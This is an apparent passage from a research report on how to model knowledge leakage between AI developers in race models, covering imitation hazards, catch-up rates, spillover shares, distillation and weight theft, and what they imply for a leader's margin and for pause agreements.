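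The imitation hazard, λ, comes from models of step-by-step innovation, which treat technology as a ladder. In the 2001 version by Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers, a follower has to climb to the leader's rung before it can take the lead. Its chance of climbing one rung, per year, is

n + λ

where n comes from its own research and λ from copying. They found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because firms that are level try hard to get ahead of each other. Too much imitation slows growth, because getting ahead no longer pays.

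The catch-up rate, φ, makes leakage depend on the size of the gap. If the leader gains g points of capability a year, the follower would gain r points without any leakage, and the gap is G points, then

follower's speed = r + φ × G

yearly change in the gap = g − r − φ × G

λ and φ are continuous rates in these equations, so they can be greater than 1. The corresponding probability or fraction for a whole year is 1 − e^(−rate). At a catch-up rate of 0.69, for example, a follower that does no research of its own closes half the gap in a year if the leader stops advancing.

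The choice between a spillover share (β) and a catch-up rate changes how a model predicts the gap between leader and follower will develop. Suppose a leader gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a follower would gain 10 without leakage. If the same effort always produces the same progress, a β of 0.35 adds 5.25 points a year to the follower's gain, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader. A β of 0.19 adds only 2.85, so the gap widens by about 2 points a year without limit. The gap stays constant only if β is exactly a third. With a catch-up rate, the gap settles at a stable size because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. The spillover share therefore suits a race to finish one project, while the catch-up rate suits a race that continues through many AI models.

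### What AI race models have assumed

Many models of AI races have no term for leakage. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently at random between zero and a maximum, µ. If two teams know each other's capabilities, µ is 1, and each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, their formula gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster. If there were also moderate leakage, with copying closing 35 per cent of every capability gap before the teams chose their precautions, the same formula would give 78 per cent.

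Models of races between states depend on the follower's position in other ways. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up. Leakage could therefore matter a great deal in their setting, because it could determine whether the laggard catches up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, focus on what states know about each other's capabilities. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

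In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader deliberately shares knowledge with the laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and gets other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is within a middle range. Measurements of copying can't supply a value for this sharing in the model, because the leader gets something in return, unlike with leakage. They could help show whether the gap is in the right range.

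*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, treats theft as a single event in which China steals the weights of the leading American model. This is closer to an imitation hazard than to a steady flow, although a story has to specify only the date of the theft, not its probability.

Gan uses a catch-up rate of 10.6 per cent a month, or about 1.28 a year. The rate is based on judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development.

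Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings at once. All of them then work from one shared frontier, as if leakage were complete and instantaneous. Nobody can get ahead, so there is no contest to win, and this removes more than 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. The results differ because a small lead still wins the prize in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas no lead is possible in Gan's extreme case. A modeller who raises leakage from zero to a moderate value should therefore not expect the benefits of complete sharing.

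### From a cost ratio to a spillover share

The simplest conversion is

β = 1 − c

Mansfield and his colleagues found a ratio of 0.65 in manufacturing, which gives a β of 0.35. The calculation assumes that copied effort is a perfect substitute for the follower's own effort, so each unit copied saves exactly one unit of work.

That assumption fails if research gets harder to speed up or extend. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin assume that the cost of research rises with the square of the result, so that doubling the result costs four times as much. A follower that has to produce only 80 per cent of the result itself then pays just 64 per cent of the cost. The conversion becomes

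β = 1 − √c

and a ratio of 0.65 gives a β of 0.19. The table applies both formulas to the averages from the manufacturing surveys.

| Where the ratio comes from | c | β = 1 − c | β = 1 − √c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield's products, all costs up to launch | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Yale survey, typical unpatented product, research only | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Yale survey, major unpatented product, research only | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
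| Yale survey, major patented product, research only | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The two formulas apply to different cost equations, and a modeller has to use the one that matches the model's. Putting 0.35 into a model with squared costs would make leakage nearly twice as high as the data support.

Both formulas also assume that a follower can use leaked knowledge without doing research of its own, but managers in the Yale survey rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology. A model could allow for this by making β smaller for followers with few researchers. Either formula gives a β of zero or below for the one product in seven that cost at least as much to copy as to invent, so an average β hides cases in which leakage saved nothing.

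For AI, a modeller should replace c with the imitation discount, which excludes the general fall in costs. If costs fall sixfold a year, the discount for DeepSeek's R1 is 0.19, and the simple formula gives a β of about 0.8. But the discount depends on a guess about o1's compute and counts all of DeepSeek's own skill as leakage, so 0.8 is a rough upper limit for this one case. A value of β should also cover the whole research effort, not just the final training run.

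### From a lag to a hazard

If the chance of copying an advance is the same at every moment until the follower succeeds, the imitation hazard is 1 divided by the average time to copy. The table applies this formula to the 18-month lag from the invented example at the start and to the range of four to eight months for open-weight models. The last column assumes that copying can't succeed in the first three months.

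| Average lag | λ per year | Chance of success within a year | λ after a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.67 | 49% | 0.8 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 78% | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 86% | 4 |
| 4 months | 3 | 95% | 12 |

A constant hazard ignores the time a follower needs for a new training run, for which Epoch AI gives an illustrative figure of three months. With a constant λ of 3 a year, a follower has a 22 per cent chance of matching the leader within one month and a 53 per cent chance within three. A model with a three-month minimum and the same four-month average sets λ to zero for three months and then to 12 a year, so the leader is safe at first and then suddenly at risk of being matched.

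This difference matters most when a short lead is decisive. If a leader needs only two months to make its advantage permanent, the follower has a 39 per cent chance of stopping it under the constant hazard of 3, and no chance under the version with a minimum. The three-month minimum applies only to followers that have to train a model. It doesn't apply to someone who downloads or steals the weights, and a rival that was already developing the same method may finish within weeks.

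A modeller can also estimate a hazard from the share of innovations that rivals copied within a given time. In Mansfield's study, rivals copied about 60 per cent of patented products within four years. If the hazard is constant, λ is −ln(0.40) ÷ 4, or about 0.23 a year. This is less than a sixth of the table's lowest value for open-weight models.

That comparison doesn't prove that knowledge leaks faster in AI than in manufacturing. In a step-by-step model, the follower climbs a rung at rate n + λ, where n is its rate without copying and λ is the rate that copying adds, so dividing 1 by the average lag gives the sum of the two. If a follower takes six months on average and would have taken 12 without copying, n and λ are both 1 per year, and the lag alone would suggest a λ of 2. The table's values are therefore upper limits on λ, which are exact only if the follower would make no progress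 by itself.

### The same lag with any amount of leakage

The catch-up rate has the same difficulty. If the gap is stable, the follower is improving as fast as the leader, so r + φG equals g, and

φ = (g − r) ÷ G

The leaders have gained about 15 ECI points a year, and the best open-weight models were about 8 points behind in early 2026. Nobody has measured r, so the table shows what three possible values imply, including how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. This time is ln(g ÷ r) ÷ φ, or G ÷ r when there is no leakage.

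| Follower's own speed (r) | Catch-up rate (φ) | Share of its progress from leakage | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 0 | 0% | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 points a year | 0.63 | 33% | 6.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 5 points a year | 1.25 | 67% | 6.4 months | 10.5 months |

The lag is the same in every row, although leakage supplies anything from none to two-thirds of the follower's progress.

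Errors in the gap matter less. Epoch AI's interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, which moves φ only between 0.45 and 0.71 if r is 10. The gap may also not be stable. If it is changing, its yearly change has to come off the top of the formula:

φ = (g − r − yearly change in G) ÷ G

If r is 10, φ is 0.38 when the gap widens by 2 points a year and 0.88 when it narrows by 2 points a year. The mixed evidence on whether the gap is closing therefore adds some uncertainty about φ, but less than the uncertainty about r does.

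Gan's results show how much can depend on this unknown. He models two countries that agree to pause AI development and pay for inspections to catch cheating. Both accumulate chips during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could catch up. Eventually the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. Gan varied how much the follower depends on leakage while keeping the follower six months behind.

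| Share of the follower's progress from leakage | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 months | Never |

The months in the last column depend on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. But the same measured lag is compatible with both an agreement that lasts a year and a half and one that can't begin.

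### What could reveal the follower's own speed?

Data on computing power are the obvious starting point. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. His fitted values then imply that the follower's own research proceeds only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. That seems too low for the top Chinese developers. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggests a figure nearer 10 per cent, and these developers may devote a larger share of their chips to research than the leaders do.

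A follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute would work at 32 per cent of the leader's speed under the same square-root assumption. In Gan's model, leakage would then supply about 55 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, instead of 81 per cent. The leader would also have to spend more on research to stay ahead. Gan calculates that the leader can do so with 0.86 per cent of its compute, because his follower's own work is so slow, but his formula gives 5 per cent for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

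On the ECI, a speed of 32 per cent means an r of 4.7 points a year and a φ of 1.28. That equals Gan's rate but doesn't confirm it, because his rate applies to a different scale of capability and his follower has far less compute. For a follower with half the leader's research compute, r would be 10.6 and φ would be 0.55.

The square-root assumption may also have the wrong form. In the scaling law behind the estimate that costs fall sixfold a year, capability depends on the logarithm of training compute. A follower with a tenth of the compute is further behind but improves just as fast, provided both budgets grow at the same rate and the follower shares in the general progress. So r equals g, and the catch-up equation gives a φ of zero. Yet such a follower would be 15 months behind without copying, and the best open-weight models are only about six months behind.

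The follower would have to make its compute about four times as effective to be six months behind. If distillation makes it three to five times as effective, in line with Epoch AI's guess, the predicted lag is between 4.6 and 8.1 months, close to the measured range. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because a threefold yearly fall in costs would give a lag of 8 to 13 months. In a model of this kind, leakage belongs in a multiplier on the follower's compute rather than in φ.

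Estimates of training compute for released models can't show whether a developer invented its improvements or learned them from others. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scores 142.2 with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its V3.2 of December 2025 scores 146.5 with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two scores have overlapping intervals, so the gain may not be real. If it is, better methods or data, whether DeepSeek's own or learned from others, must explain most of it, because training compute barely rose.

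Data on the whole research effort would be more useful: how many chips a developer uses for experiments, how many researchers it has, how experienced they are and how quickly all of these grow. Staff numbers matter because compute alone may overstate or understate what a developer can do. If speed depended on the square root of staff as well as of compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and half its researchers would have an r of 3.4 rather than 4.7. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed some of the compute figures in their filings to go public, but the leading American companies have published much less.

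Changes in access could provide a more direct test. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by 90 per cent or more. Suppose a follower that depended on Claude's outputs then slowed from 15 points a year to 13, with the same staff and chips. This would suggest that the outputs had added 2 points a year. Dividing that by a gap of 8 points gives their contribution to φ, 0.25. The test fails if the follower switches to another company's model.

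Researchers could also compare the follower's speed at different gaps. If it gains 15 points a year when it is 8 points behind and 18 when it is 12 points behind, φ is 0.75 and r is 9, as long as r hasn't changed in between. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, made a similar comparison using scores from LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. The scores covered 12 developers and eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. New models improved more in the categories where their developer had been further behind its best rival. An extra 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 points of extra improvement.

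Using that 0.48 as a catch-up rate would be wrong. It applies to each release rather than each year, so if the leader did not improve, two releases a year would close 73 per cent of a gap and four would close 93 per cent. More importantly, Raman and colleagues split the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength, and found that developers improved most where they were weak, not simply where a rival was unusually strong. If copying explained the pattern, a stronger rival should have helped, because developers would have had more to learn from it. Developers can also improve a neglected skill through their own work, and weak skills may be easier to improve. Fast catch-up is therefore no better evidence of leakage than a short lag is.

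### Ideas, outputs and weights need separate terms

A single leakage parameter would give wrong results when conditions change, because a measure that reduces one kind of leakage can leave others unaffected. Blocking distillers doesn't stop a company's researchers from leaving, and protecting the weights better doesn't stop customers from collecting outputs. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still eliminate much of a developer's lead. A model that counts only weight theft as leakage would omit these operations.

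Ideas and outputs can each have a catch-up rate, but they act on different gaps. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and start to earn money and create risk, only after a deployment lag. Distillation has to wait for that deployment because customers can't query an unreleased model, while ideas can leak as soon as the leader has them. If h is the number of years that the leader holds its models back, and G is the gap to its best internal model, then

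yearly change in the gap = g − r − φ(ideas) × G − φ(outputs) × (G − g × h)

The last term is zero once the follower has caught up with the leader's public model. A leader that gains 15 points a year and holds its models back for three months has an internal model 3.75 points better than its public one. Distillers can't close that gap, however many outputs they collect. The rate for ideas should also be a net figure, since Epoch AI points out that leaders learn from followers too.

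Weights need an imitation hazard, because theft is a one-time jump. If the thief learns nothing else, the gap in research stays the same, while the leader's margin in available models starts again from zero and grows by g points a year until it is back at G. If thefts happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the average margin is

(g ÷ λ) × (1 − e^(−λG ÷ g))

With a g of 15 and a G of 8, one theft every five years lowers the average margin from 8 points to 7.6, and one theft a year lowers it to 6.2. The average understates the danger if the follower needs only a moment of parity to do harm. If the leader releases its weights openly, rivals get them on the day of release, so their access doesn't depend on chance.

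The next table lists candidate values. "Measured" means researchers observed the quantity or asked firms about it, "inferred" means it follows from a measurement and a stated assumption, and "assumed" means it is a guess.

| Parameter | What it covers | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio, c | Legal copying of manufactured products | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Measured |
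| Spillover share, β | Ideas | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Inferred from c, with perfect substitutes |
| Lag, L | Open-weight models, by any route including own research | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | Measured |
| Hazard, λ | The same | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Inferred from L, with a constant hazard |
| Own speed, r | The follower's own research | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Assumed |
| Catch-up rate, φ | Ideas and outputs together | 0 | 0.63 | 1.25 | Inferred from the assumed r |
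| Catch-up rate, φ | Ideas alone, or outputs alone | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 | Assumed to be half of the above |
| Compute multiplier | Outputs, in place of a catch-up rate | 1 | 3 | 5 | Assumed, from Epoch AI's guess |
| Hazard, λ | Theft of weights | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | Assumed |

The measured rows describe either old manufacturing industries or a lag that doesn't separate out the effect of leakage. Every value for leakage between AI developers depends on at least one guess. No evidence supports the equal split between ideas and outputs, which is only a starting point for testing a model.

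The rows for r and φ should also be used together, by drawing r first and calculating φ from it. A model that draws both at random will sometimes combine an r of 15 with a φ of 1.25, so that the follower soon catches up completely, and sometimes an r of 5 with a φ of zero, so that the gap grows by 10 points a year. Neither result matches the fairly steady gap of recent years.

### What changes the leader's margin most?

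Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and the gap is stable. The table shows the gap one year after one of the three speeds or rates falls by half and everything else stays the same. Each column uses one of the three pairs of r and φ that fit the present gap.

| Halved for one year | r = 15, φ = 0 | r = 10, φ = 0.63 | r = 5, φ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Leakage (φ) | 8.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
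| Follower's own speed (r) | 15.5 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Leader's speed (g) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

In every column, the leader's own speed changes the margin at least as much as anything else does. In the first column, halving it reduces the margin by 7.5 points, exactly as much as halving the follower's speed would increase it. In the other two columns, the loss is larger than either gain. It is therefore a mistake to measure leakage carefully for a race model but guess how much a cautious leader would slow down.

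Which of the follower's two parameters affects the gap more depends on r. Restricting the follower's chips or staff widens the gap more than better secrecy does if the follower makes most of its progress through its own research, but less if it gets most of its progress from the leader. The two are about equally effective when leakage supplies roughly half of the follower's progress.

Gan compares similar measures by how much longer they would let a leader pause. In his main case, where leakage supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, halving the leakage rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. His comparison leaves out the cost and feasibility of both measures, so it can't show which one a government should choose.
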